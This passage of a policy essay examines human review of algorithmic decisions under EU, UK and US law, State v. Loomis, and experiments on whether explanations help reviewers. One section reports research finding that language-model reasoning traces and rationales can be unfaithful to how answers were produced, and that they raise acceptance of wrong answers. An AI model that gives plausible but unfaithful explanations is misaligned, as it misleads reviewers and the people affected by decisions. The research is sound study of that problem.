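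The explanation goes to the person scored, so a customer who obtains it may know more about the score than the shop assistant who turned her away. She is entitled to it because the decision was automated. If the operator had asked an employee to weigh each assessment seriously, she could still have been refused, but with a weaker claim to an explanation of the score.

### The EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, was written for decisions that a human takes with a system's help, and it does not contain the word "solely". The text in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* covers anyone subject to a decision that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of most kinds of high-risk system, if the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can demand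 a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Annex III lists the high-risk systems, including many tools for public benefits, credit, policing, migration and the courts.

Article 86 entitles the claimant to less information about the score than the Dun & Bradstreet ruling does. An office could perhaps satisfy the article by saying that the system flagged her file and that a reviewer then found a missing contract. That would explain the system's role and the main reason for the decision, which is more than any Dutch parent was told, but not what raised the score.

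The Act also imposes duties meant to ensure that the reviewer can do her job. Under Article 14, whoever develops a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and disregard or reverse it, and they must be aware that they may rely on it too much. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

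These duties would help a reviewer who receives only a number, but they don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before they were due to start. Under the amended *Article 113*, Articles 14 and 26 will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The National Law Review includes credit assessment and law enforcement among the uses affected by the 16-month delay.

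The amendment did not postpone the separate chapter that contains Article 86, so the right to an explanation appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment did postpone the provision that classifies the Annex III systems as high-risk. An agency could argue that no system listed in Annex III is legally high-risk until December 2027. A claimant could reply that the list already exists and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to delay the right. Until a court rules on this, people cannot count on getting an explanation under the Act.

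Once the classification rules apply, an agency may also try to show that its system is not high-risk because it does not materially influence decisions. The Act allows this exemption for systems that, for example, perform narrow procedural tasks or only prepare for a human assessment. But it does not exempt systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about them. Scoring individuals for fraud or reoffending would normally count as profiling, so having a reviewer should not be enough to exempt such a system.

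Since February 2025, the Act has banned the use of AI systems to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. Having an officer review the score is therefore not enough to avoid the ban unless the officer already had such facts before seeing it.

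### The British test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The separate data rules for the police now include a similar test.

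The test is stricter than a literal reading of "solely", because a clerk who approves everything without thinking no longer counts as human involvement. But failing the test now has milder consequences for an organisation. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not cover earlier decisions. Except where sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin are involved, an organisation can now usually automate a significant decision if it tells the person, lets them comment on it and contest it, and provides human intervention on request.

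The standard for meaningful human involvement is still partly open. According to a Chambers commentary for employers, a human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome. Both conditions are sensible, but they don't cover what the reviewer does with that authority, so even the reviewer with 42 minutes for a four-hour check meets them.

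The data protection regulator, the ICO, published updated draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), on 31 March 2026. An accompanying impact assessment (ICO, 2026) mentions evidence that organisations have applied meaningful involvement inconsistently. The law firm Kennedys, in *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, advises clients to watch for regulations that define meaningful involvement. Ministers could use these regulations to set a minimum standard or to make a brief check sufficient.

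A claimant would find it hard to show that the reviewer gave a recommendation no thought, because a reviewer who accepts it without thinking leaves the same file as one who accepts it after an hour's work. Data protection law helps her by placing a general duty on organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply. An office that claims meaningful involvement should therefore be able to produce some evidence of it, such as the time spent on each case or the share of recommendations that staff rejected. The Home Office's assurance about human review of IPIC's recommendations would not be enough by itself.

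### "A principal basis" in Washington

American federal agencies have no equivalent of Article 22, but they do have instructions from the White House. The current instructions are in the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025 to replace a Biden administration memo. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) were struck by how much the two memos have in common. Both require agencies to adopt minimum safeguards or stop using the system. Friedler worked on the Biden memo, so she may be inclined to see its influence, but the overlap is plain from the text.

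The safeguards apply to *high-impact* AI, whose output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems in advance, assess their impact, monitor them and train staff to interpret their output. When appropriate, affected people must be able to get a timely human review and to appeal. None of the safeguards requires the agency to tell affected people what raised a score.

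OMB also listed uses of AI that agencies must presume to be high-impact when the output is a principal basis for their action. The list includes police risk assessments of individuals, risk assessments of foreign nationals and the detection of benefits fraud. Even very simple models count as AI, but software that only follows rules written by people does not. The Dutch childcare model would have qualified because it learned its points from past cases. But Toeslagen could have argued that the model's output was not a basis for stopping a benefit, because it only determined which file a reviewer opened.

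According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) decided that 46 of its AI uses were not high-impact, although the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) presumes that such uses are. For most of the 46, DHS's reason was that the technology only supports a decision and is not the principal basis for it. The list of AI uses that DHS published in January 2026 classified another 51 active uses as high-impact and 108 as not.

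One of the 46 is ELITE, a tool that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) bought from the software company Palantir and that DHS lists as *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*. It uses language models to extract addresses from documents such as warrants and criminal records, and officers use the results to decide which leads to pursue. The department's justification is that the outputs "are limited to normalized address data", that officers review and validate them before acting, and that enforcement decisions rest on the full investigation.

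This is partly persuasive, because comparing an extracted address with the warrant it came from is far easier than checking a prediction that someone will abscond. If the tool only copies addresses into a standard format, its mistakes resemble a typist's. But a wrong address can still send armed officers to the wrong door, so it matters a good deal whether officers make the comparison. The department's entry gives no figures on how often they do.

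The argument that human review exempts a tool is weaker. OMB wrote that a tool can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so having a reviewer isn't enough to exempt it. The definition also refers to *a* principal basis, not the only one, so an output could qualify even if the officer also relied on their own investigation. Just Security reports that DHS used the human review argument under the Biden memo, classifying tools for translating and extracting information from emails and phones as not affecting rights because a human reviews the output.

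In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) calls the department's defence a fallacy, because people can't review an output without being influenced by it. She works for Democracy Forward, a legal group, but writes in a personal capacity. Her best example is a surveillance tower that scans the border and alerts agents when it detects something likely to be a person. The department says the AI "merely alerts" agents to an item it was trained to detect. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go.

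She has a good case about the towers, because an agent may look at the picture before setting out but will not look at pictures of people the system ignored. Her general claim goes further than the evidence, though. The caseworkers in Douglas County saw the scores and usually did what they had already planned. An output can influence a reviewer without becoming a principal basis for the decision. Finding out which has happened requires a study of the reviewer's decisions, but the department has described its procedure and its critics have mostly described human psychology.

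DHS did not exempt every tool that had a human reviewer. Its list of high-impact tools included ICE's Hurricane Score, which rated migrants living in the community from one to five on their risk of absconding, and Mobile Fortify, an app that officers use to identify people by their faces and fingerprints. But FedScoop reported that in January ICE was already using the app without having completed an impact assessment or set up a way to appeal.

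The department had until 3 April 2026 to make its high-impact tools comply or stop using them. It did not update its inventory until July, by which time it had retired the Hurricane Score. It had also moved a few tools out of the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. For a visa database with facial recognition, it said the outputs were not a principal basis for any decision. For an app that lets travellers verify their identity, it gave no reason and deleted its earlier description of safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, called the app's entry perhaps the most troubling. The lack of a reason also seems to conflict with the memo, which requires agencies to publish a summary and justification each time they decide that a presumed high-impact tool is not one.

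### A secret score at sentencing

The leading American case on a human decision made with a secret score is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in July 2016. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending from an interview and the person's criminal record. Loomis scored as high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned this, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

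Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, would not reveal how it weighed the factors. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, because he couldn't check whether the score was accurate. He also objected that the score was based on groups of people rather than on him, and that it took his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments. The justices reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and the criminal record that went into the score, even if he couldn't see what the software did with them.

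That reply addresses only some of the possible errors. Loomis could have pointed out the mistake if the report had listed someone else's conviction, but he had no way to discover whether the software gave far too much weight to a question about his friends. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling goes further because it requires the company to explain how it used the data as well as which data it used.

The Wisconsin court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges may use such scores. A judge may consider one when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and what conditions to impose. She may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe. She must explain the factors other than the score that independently support the sentence.

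These restrictions are difficult to apply. A judge may consider a score when deciding whether a man can be supervised safely in the community. If she concludes, partly because of the score, that he can't, prison is often the only option left, even though the score was not supposed to determine whether he is imprisoned.

The court also required any report that contains COMPAS scores to include a written warning for judges. The warning must state that the company keeps its method secret, that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders and not particular individuals, and that some studies have questioned whether the tool rates minority offenders' risk too high. It must also state that nobody had yet validated the tool for Wisconsin's population and that its developers did not design it for sentencing.

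A judge who reads this warning learns that she should be cautious, but not how cautious to be or in which cases. The text is the same for every defendant. Such reminders did not reliably help the students in the flight simulator, even though they had gauges to check. A judge has nothing comparable to check a COMPAS score against.

The duty to give independent reasons is more useful, because an appeals court can examine them. But a judge who has seen the score may find reasons to match it. Loomis's judge said later that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. Given the charges and the record, he may well have been right, but no one could test this. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but also wanted judges to record the tool's strengths and weaknesses. She complained that the court had struggled to get answers about how COMPAS worked.

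### What the reviewer can say, and to whom

These rules differ in who has to explain, and in what they have to explain.

| Rule | Who explains | What | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, if the score determines the decision | The organisation that produced the score | Which data it used and how | The person scored |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that took the decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The person affected |
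| British Act, if a human was meaningfully involved | The organisation | What the human contributed | The regulator or a court, if challenged |
| M-25-21 | The agency | Why a presumed high-impact tool is not one | OMB and the public |
| *Loomis* | The judge | Reasons for the sentence other than the score | The defendant and the appeals court |

Only *Loomis* requires the person who makes the decision to give her own reasons, which she can do without knowing what produced the score. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires the company that made the score to explain it, but requires nothing from the employee who acted on it. Someone who wanted to challenge both the prediction and an official's use of it would need both kinds of explanation.

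The man who asks why the office picked him from among the 575 could get a different response under each rule. If a court accepted that the flag determined the decision, the GDPR would entitle him to learn that a long journey to the childcare centre had raised his score. Under Article 86, he might hear that the system had flagged him and that the reviewer had then found an error in his claim. M-25-21 would let him ask for another human to look at the file. A rule like the one in *Loomis* would require the reviewer to name something other than the score that justified what she did. She could do that for cutting his benefit if she had found an error, but not for opening his file if she had only the flag when she chose it.

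## Do explanations shown to the reviewer improve the decision?

Some of these rules entitle a claimant to learn what raised his score. Experiments so far suggest that showing the reviewer the same information does little to make her decisions more accurate. It often leads her to accept more of the system's advice, including wrong advice. The case that explanations make a decision easier to challenge is stronger, but it rests more on argument than on experiments, and it depends on the explanation being true.

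### What the screen could show

Suppose a father's application for childcare benefit scores 0.80. The reviewer's screen could list the factors that most affected the score, such as a long journey to the childcare centre. It could show similar past applications and their outcomes. It could also show a change that would have altered the score, as the EU's Court of Justice suggested for customers refused credit. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) treats these as the most common types of explanation in decision-support systems.

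Some systems also display an uncertainty range, such as 0.60 to 0.90. The range helps the reviewer judge how far to trust the score, but doesn't show what produced it. A newer option is to have a language model write a short rationale for the result.

If the model is a scorecard, like the Dutch one, the office can read the factors directly from it. For a more complex model, engineers usually need a separate method, such as changing the inputs slightly and recording how the score changes. The factors shown on the screen are then an estimate, which can be wrong even if the score is right.

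### Plausible but unfaithful

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes how the system produced its output. Suppose the father's 0.80 came from an invented scorecard that starts everyone at 0.10, adds 0.45 for applicants who are not Dutch and 0.25 for a long journey. The number of childcare hours does not affect the score. A language model asked to explain the score writes that the father claims 60 hours a week, which is a lot for someone with a part-time job.

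The hours did not affect his score of 0.80. Changing the 60 to 30 would leave the score the same, whereas changing his citizenship to Dutch would lower it to 0.35. A reviewer would still probably find an explanation that cited the hours sensible, and it might even lead her to a real mistake in the claim. An explanation that mentioned only the journey would be harder to recognize as misleading, because it would be true but leave out the larger factor.

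Some language models produce a "reasoning trace" before they answer, which looks like a record of how they reached the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite evidence that these traces do not faithfully represent the computation behind the answer. They add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary instead of the trace itself. For part of their own experiment, they had one model write explanations for another model's answers. These explanations could give reasons why an answer was right, but could not show how the other model had reached it.

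*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) uses "faithfulness" in a looser sense, meaning only that the reasoning supports the output. The rationale about 60 hours could pass that test, since long hours are some reason for suspicion. According to earlier work it cites, many explanations from language models fail even this test. Readers may not notice when an explanation is unfaithful. Palod and colleagues describe a study in which people who saw one answer at a time found answers with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as answers with genuine ones.

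### More agreement, little more accuracy

In early experiments, people made more accurate decisions when a system explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that the system in these experiments was much more accurate than the people. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with the system's help, but the system alone was right 87% of the time. An explanation would therefore have raised people's accuracy even if it merely persuaded them to agree with the system, and the decisions would have been more accurate still if the system had made them alone.

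Bansal and colleagues chose tasks that people and the AI system did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from an American law school entrance test. Some participants saw the system's recommendation and its confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, such as the words in a review that most influenced the recommendation.

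Participants judging beer reviews were right 89% of the time without highlighted words as explanations and 88% of the time with them. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either, even when a person had written them. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the recommended answer helped people when that answer was right and misled them when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, people with explanations did somewhat better on the cases the system got wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, so they may have learned to rely on the system less.

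Later research has found a small benefit at most. Haag combined the results of 27 articles. Among the 7,706 participants in the comparison of advice with and without explanations, explanations raised accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations. If reviewers in an office were right 70% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, they would gain about one point. Compared with no advice at all, advice with an explanation raised accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations, or about five points in the same office. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the advice itself.

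Even the small gain is doubtful. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the gain was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero, while in those with the highest risk it was 0.28. Explanations that listed factors did slightly better than those that showed similar cases or changes that would have altered the score, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The estimate for showing such changes was −0.02, with enough uncertainty to allow for a modest benefit or harm, so these explanations may not help the reviewer even when they help a refused customer find an error in her data.

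### Catching the system's mistakes

Explanations can make a reviewer more accurate without making them better at spotting bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants who saw written explanations followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for those who did not. Those who saw explanations rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% for the others, a difference that may be due to chance. Overall accuracy was about three percentage points higher with explanations, because most of the advice was right and people followed more of it.

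A gain measured with an accurate system may not carry over to one that is usually wrong. Suppose a reviewer treats each of the 575 flags as advice to pursue the person, and responds to explanations as these participants did. With explanations, she would pursue about four more of the 80 people who are rightly suspected, but also about 11 more of the 495 who are not, so her accuracy would fall. This is only an illustration, because the 11 comes from the difference that may be due to chance, and a reviewer who knew that six flags in seven were wrong would probably follow fewer of them.

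Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants the AI's separate assessments of a car's photographs and specifications. When the two assessments agreed, people who could see them rejected only 25% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% among those who could not. The agreement should not have reassured participants, because both assessments came from the same underlying model and the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not they agreed. A caseworker who sees three factors that all suggest fraud could make a similar mistake if all three come from one faulty record.

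Explanations that make an AI's suggestions easy to check can help people catch its errors. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which 731 online participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The researchers measured *overreliance*, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

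In large mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the screen highlighted the AI's path. Highlighting made no difference in small mazes, probably because people could easily solve them on their own. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help either, since following them took a lot of work. When the path changed colour wherever it went through a wall, none of the 15 people tested accepted a wrong suggestion. People also relied on the AI less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. These results support the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it, like the reviewer deciding whether to check 25 old addresses.

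A path through a wall proves that a suggested maze solution is wrong, but few case files offer such proof. A list of factors behind a fraud score proves nothing about the claim, but it can direct the reviewer to something she can check. If the screen puts the father's recorded address next to the one on his latest invoice, she can compare them in seconds. If it shows only "distance: high", she still has to find both documents. Palod and colleagues cite a study of language models that is consistent with this. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources made them rely less on the wrong ones.

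### Learning when to trust the system

Explanations may be more useful to people who find out afterwards whether the advice was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies of people working with an AI. They compared each combination of person and AI with whichever of the two did better alone. When people got explanations but no feedback on the right answers, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they got both, it did better by 0.30, though the uncertainty range includes zero.

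This does not show that explanations do harm without feedback, because it compares pairs given an explanation with the better partner working alone, not with the same pairs without one. Only ten of the 74 studies gave any feedback, and none tested its effect by giving it to only some participants, so other differences between the studies may have affected the results. Another reason for caution is that participants in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, who learned the right answer after every case, did just as well with the system's help whether or not it included explanations. Either way, they did better than people or the system alone.

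Many reviewers would get little useful feedback, because usually no one learns what a detained defendant would have done if released, or whether a dropped flag was correct. Any feedback they do get may arrive months later. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that late or unreliable feedback makes learning harder.

### Rationales from language models

Palod and colleagues tested written rationales on 125 high school graduates, in five groups of 25. Each person judged whether each of an AI's answers to eight hard problems in maths, physics or chemistry was correct. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but generally not enough to solve the problem, much like a reviewer who cannot recalculate a score.

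| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 45% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 48% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 42% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% |

(The last column follows from the published figures for right answers accepted and overall accuracy.)

The full trace and the one-sided argument made people much more willing to accept right answers, but no better at rejecting wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations increase false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Their figures do not support this, because false trust was highest, at 47%, in the group that saw no explanation. However, people who saw the one-sided argument accepted the most wrong answers.

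Participants judged wrong answers best when they saw arguments on both sides, and a benefits office could try this at little expense. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the six-point lead over no explanation could easily be luck. Bansal and colleagues had also shown some of their participants the case for a second answer, and accuracy did not improve significantly.

All these experiments recruited members of the public. Trained staff might use explanations better because they know which factors matter in their work, or they might need them less. Mishra and colleagues cite research on medical imaging in which more detailed output helped the least experienced people most. In the mid-Atlantic study, the closest example from a real court, bail judges could see the factors behind each score, yet most did worse than the system. The study had no comparison group of judges who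 saw only the score, so the explanations may still have improved their decisions.

### Reasons made up afterwards

Haag's figures cover only accuracy, and none of the experiments above tested whether people could justify their decisions to someone else. That ability matters even if accuracy stays the same. Suppose a supervisor asks the reviewer why she stopped the father's benefit. If she mentions the 60 hours as well as the score, the supervisor can ask whether he really claimed them.

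The reviewer's answer may be a rationalisation, a reason she found after she had made up her mind. People do this without a computer's help, and the Douglas County caseworkers' guesses about faulty scores may be an example. A language model makes it easier, because the reviewer can copy a fluent paragraph into the file. The file then contains a justification that played no part in the score and perhaps none in her decision. The justification may also persuade her supervisor. Bansal and colleagues mention psychological research in which people's explanations persuaded listeners even when they were wrong.

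Other people can test a stated reason even though, as the sceptic rightly says, it is poor evidence of what caused the decision. The supervisor can check the invoice to see if the father claimed 60 hours, and ask whether the law allows hours to count against him. She can also look up other parents who claimed 60 hours. If the reviewer took no action against most of them, the hours do not explain why she treated this father differently. The judge in the New York street stops case did something similar with the police's own forms. The legal argument that officers must state their suspicions relies partly on the idea that others can test a stated reason.

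If the office has kept the version of the model that produced the score, a supervisor with access to it can also catch the false explanation by changing the hours and running the model again. Nobody can rerun a police officer's decision this way, so false explanations of a model's score are easier to expose than a person's rationalisations.

The father usually can't run that test himself, and a false explanation could leave him worse off than no explanation. He might spend weeks collecting invoices to prove his hours, then find that his score has not changed. A language model could then produce another plausible reason, and he would have to start again. To prevent this, the office would have to check the explanation against the model before anyone relied on it, and keep the original wording in the file. A plain list of factors taken from the model would be easier to check than a well-written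 paragraph, and would give him a better basis for an appeal.

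## Which duties make a reviewer answerable?

An accurate list of factors would show the father what raised his score, but not why the reviewer opened his file rather than his neighbour's, or why she then stopped his benefit. An office can impose duties that make her answer those questions. Some make it harder to defer to a score, and others make it harder to use one selectively. They are all based on the assumption that people decide more carefully when they expect to answer for the result.

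### Answering for the process or the outcome

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested that assumption in an experiment published in 2000. Students again flew a simulator with an imperfect automated aid, but this time the researchers told some of them that they would have to justify how they had done. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors. An office that makes its reviewers answer only for how many files they close may not get the same benefit.

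The results for professionals are less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of computerised aircraft through simulated flights and found that making some of them accountable for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Wilkins, in a thesis on the subject, considers it unclear how far the older findings on accountability apply to people who work with today's automated systems.

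In an interview with Beck (2017), the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve people's judgment. Accountability helps only when people know before they decide that they will have to answer to someone they respect, whose views they don't know, and when they don't feel pressed to defend what they have already said or done. A reviewer who knows that her manager wants the backlog cleared can guess which answer will please him. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with staff of several advertising agencies, in which accountability sometimes led them to stress the information their colleagues would find acceptable over the most accurate information.

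It also matters what a reviewer has to answer for. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, distinguish between answering for the process, meaning how someone reached a decision, and answering for the outcome, meaning how it turned out. A reviewer who phones a parent about a claim, compares the invoices with it and clears it has followed a good process, even if the invoices later prove to be forged and the outcome is bad.

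Laboratory studies mostly favour process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experiments in which people who had to explain their methods searched for information more thoroughly and judged probabilities better. But participants usually didn't know which methods their questioner approved of, so they had to think of a defence that would satisfy anyone. In an office with an approved procedure, the safest defence is to have followed it, even if it is bad. The experimenters also often held people accountable for process by interviewing them, but for outcomes only by paying a bonus, so part of the benefit may have come from treating people with respect.

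*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance (2011)* reports three further studies in which process accountability had an advantage over outcome accountability in simple tasks, but not in complex ones where people have to judge a combination of clues as a whole. Comparing claimed hours with an invoice seems to be a simple task, while deciding whether a child is safe at home seems complex.

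### Written reasons for accepting and rejecting

The most familiar duty is to write down a reason for each decision. The Home Office's rule for IPIC requires a reason only when a reviewer rejects the software's recommendation, so a reviewer who is unsure saves work by agreeing. Requiring reasons for acceptances too removes that incentive. Someone can also compare the written reason with the reviewer's other files, which helps guard against selective action.

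The best evidence on written reasons comes from the New York police. Officers already had to record the details of each street stop in their notebooks, but they did not have to hand the notes in. On 5 March 2013, the chief of patrol ordered them to copy the notes and give the copies to a supervisor after every shift. In *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform*, Mummolo analysed more than three million stops from 2008 to 2015 and found that the share producing evidence of the suspected crime rose sharply as soon as the order took effect. Officers told Mummolo that they expected more scrutiny and became more cautious, and one thought the commanders were "trying to find a reason to penalize" people.

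Violent crime did not noticeably change, though officers may have found fewer weapons over the following months and years. There is no evidence that racial differences in the success rate disappeared, and there are some signs that it improved most in whiter neighbourhoods. The order came shortly before the *Floyd* trial, a day after the plaintiffs had asked for this reform, so some officers may have been reacting to the lawsuit. Still, the notebooks alone had not been enough, which suggests that reasons work when someone with power over the writer reads them.

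A duty to write reasons also takes time from the reviewing it is meant to improve. At five minutes per reason, writing one for each of the 575 flags would take about 48 of the reviewer's 400 hours.

### How reasons turn into boilerplate

A more serious objection is that the reasons reviewers give may stop reflecting what they found. A new reviewer might at first describe what she found in each file. Her supervisor questions some notes and accepts others, and she learns which phrases to use. Colleagues copy them, and eventually someone adds them to a menu on the form. She can then select a phrase without checking the file for the fact it describes.

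Fagan and Geller (2015), in *Following the Script*, found something similar in the records of 4.4 million New York stops. Officers chose from a list of standard grounds and could add a few words of their own. Over time, their choices settled into recognisable patterns that differed by the suspect's race and the neighbourhood. Fagan and Geller conclude that these shared scripts defeat the requirement that suspicion concern the individual. The police department also pressured officers to make stops, so an officer who lacked grounds had an incentive to borrow them from a script. A former officer among their students complained that "we are trained how to make stops, not when to make them."

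Penalosa (2016), who worked as a federal law enforcement officer, warns that standard phrases let officers who have made an illegal stop "reverse-engineer" the suspicion they needed beforehand. A benefits reviewer could do the same by deciding to cut a benefit and then searching the file for faults.

An auditor can look for the same fact in files the reviewer did not pursue, as with the father's 60 hours. Suppose she wrote "inconsistent documents" in 70 of the 100 cases she pursued, and the auditor finds documents just as inconsistent in 320 of the other 475. That is 70% against 67%, so the phrase barely explains why she chose those 100. The office could also reject general phrases and require a specific fact and where it appears, such as an invoice of 3 March for 20 hours against a claim for 30. She could still pick the fact after choosing the case, but the parent would at least have something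 to dispute.

### A provisional judgment before the score

Reasons written after the reviewer has seen the score don't show what she would have done without it. An office can find out by having her read the file and record a provisional decision before she opens the score. If she then changes her mind, the record will contain both decisions.

Recording a provisional decision before seeing the score counters deference by making the reviewer look at the evidence first. It also exposes selective adherence, which final decisions alone can hide. Suppose she provisionally drops the cases of 50 citizens and 50 foreigners, all of whom turn out to have scores above 0.9. She then changes her mind about 5 of the citizens and 20 of the foreigners. Each of the 25 reversals looks reasonable on its own because the person had a high score, but comparing her provisional and final decisions across the two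 groups shows that she found high scores more convincing for foreigners.

Green cites experiments in which people used an algorithm's advice better after making a preliminary decision, and he thinks the method deserves further testing. But a reviewer who has already committed to a decision may disregard a good score. The caseworkers in Douglas County almost never changed their minds.

Independent judgment is also difficult in practice when an office sends the reviewer only flagged files, because she knows before she starts reading that the system flagged the person. The office could mix in unflagged files without identifying them. But if it added 115 to the 575 flagged files, she could expect to find fewer than one true case among the 115, so nearly all the extra reading would serve only to keep her judgment independent.

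### An independent fact before any coercive step

An office could use a score to choose which files a reviewer opens, but require her to confirm a fact that was not used to calculate the score before she stops a payment, cuts a benefit or detains anyone. For example, a family's distance from its childcare centre would not count if it had helped to raise the score.

Suppose claimed hours exceed invoiced hours in 60% of the true cases on the list and 5% of the others, and that the model does not use invoices. A reviewer who checked all 575 cases would find the discrepancy in 48 true cases and about 25 false ones. If she acted only on those cases, she would be right about two thirds of the time instead of 14%. The other 32 true cases show no such discrepancy, so she would need other evidence to act on them.

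The rule works directly against deference because the reviewer can't act on the score alone. It would also have prevented the Dutch office from withholding payments as soon as the model selected a file. It does less to prevent selective action, since the reviewer still decides which files to search closely for a discrepancy.

The main objection is that strict rules make such facts easy to find. When a family can lose its whole benefit over a missing signature, a reviewer who searches long enough will find something in most files. The fact therefore has to be serious enough to justify the reviewer's action. The rule can also be too slow in an emergency, such as a report that a child is in danger tonight.

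### Fixed rules for which flags to pursue

The office can prevent selective action by taking the choice of files away from the reviewer. It could require her to review the 100 files with the highest scores, or it could draw 100 of the 575 by lot. A lottery finds only about 14 true cases, but it treats everyone on the list alike. If a man asks why he was chosen rather than his neighbour, the complete and true answer is that his file was drawn by lot.

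The bail study in the mid-Atlantic city supports fixed rules on average, but such rules would have stopped the few judges whose overrides helped. Fixed rules also don't correct a faulty model. Reviewers required to take the highest-scoring cases from the Dutch model would have applied its points for citizenship every time.

As a compromise, the office could fill 90 of the 100 places by rank and let the reviewer choose the other 10. If her choices regularly turn out better than the 10 files they displaced, the office has grounds to let her choose more.

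### Logs of what the reviewer saw and did

A log records which version of the model produced the score, what was on the screen, which documents the reviewer opened, how long she spent and what she decided. If she accepted 40 recommendations in 20 minutes without opening a document, an investigator can see that she deferred to the model. The log also protects her, because she can use it to prove that her screen never showed the grounds for a score, or that her manager left her 42 minutes for a four-hour check.

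Logs are useful to researchers too. The study of wrong scores in Allegheny County depended on records of what the workers had seen.

But a log records only clicks, and a reviewer who knows this can open every document and leave it on the screen while she answers her email. Close monitoring may also worsen her attitude to the work. Patil and colleagues cite a good deal of research in which people reacted badly to controls that treated them as lazy or incompetent. If the pilots checked more because they felt responsible, an office that makes its reviewers feel distrusted could lead them to check less.

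### A second reviewer

Having two people check each recommendation would let fewer errors through if they made mistakes independently. In the first simulator experiment, students followed about 65% of the wrong recommendations. At that rate, two independent reviewers would both miss the same error only about 42% of the time.

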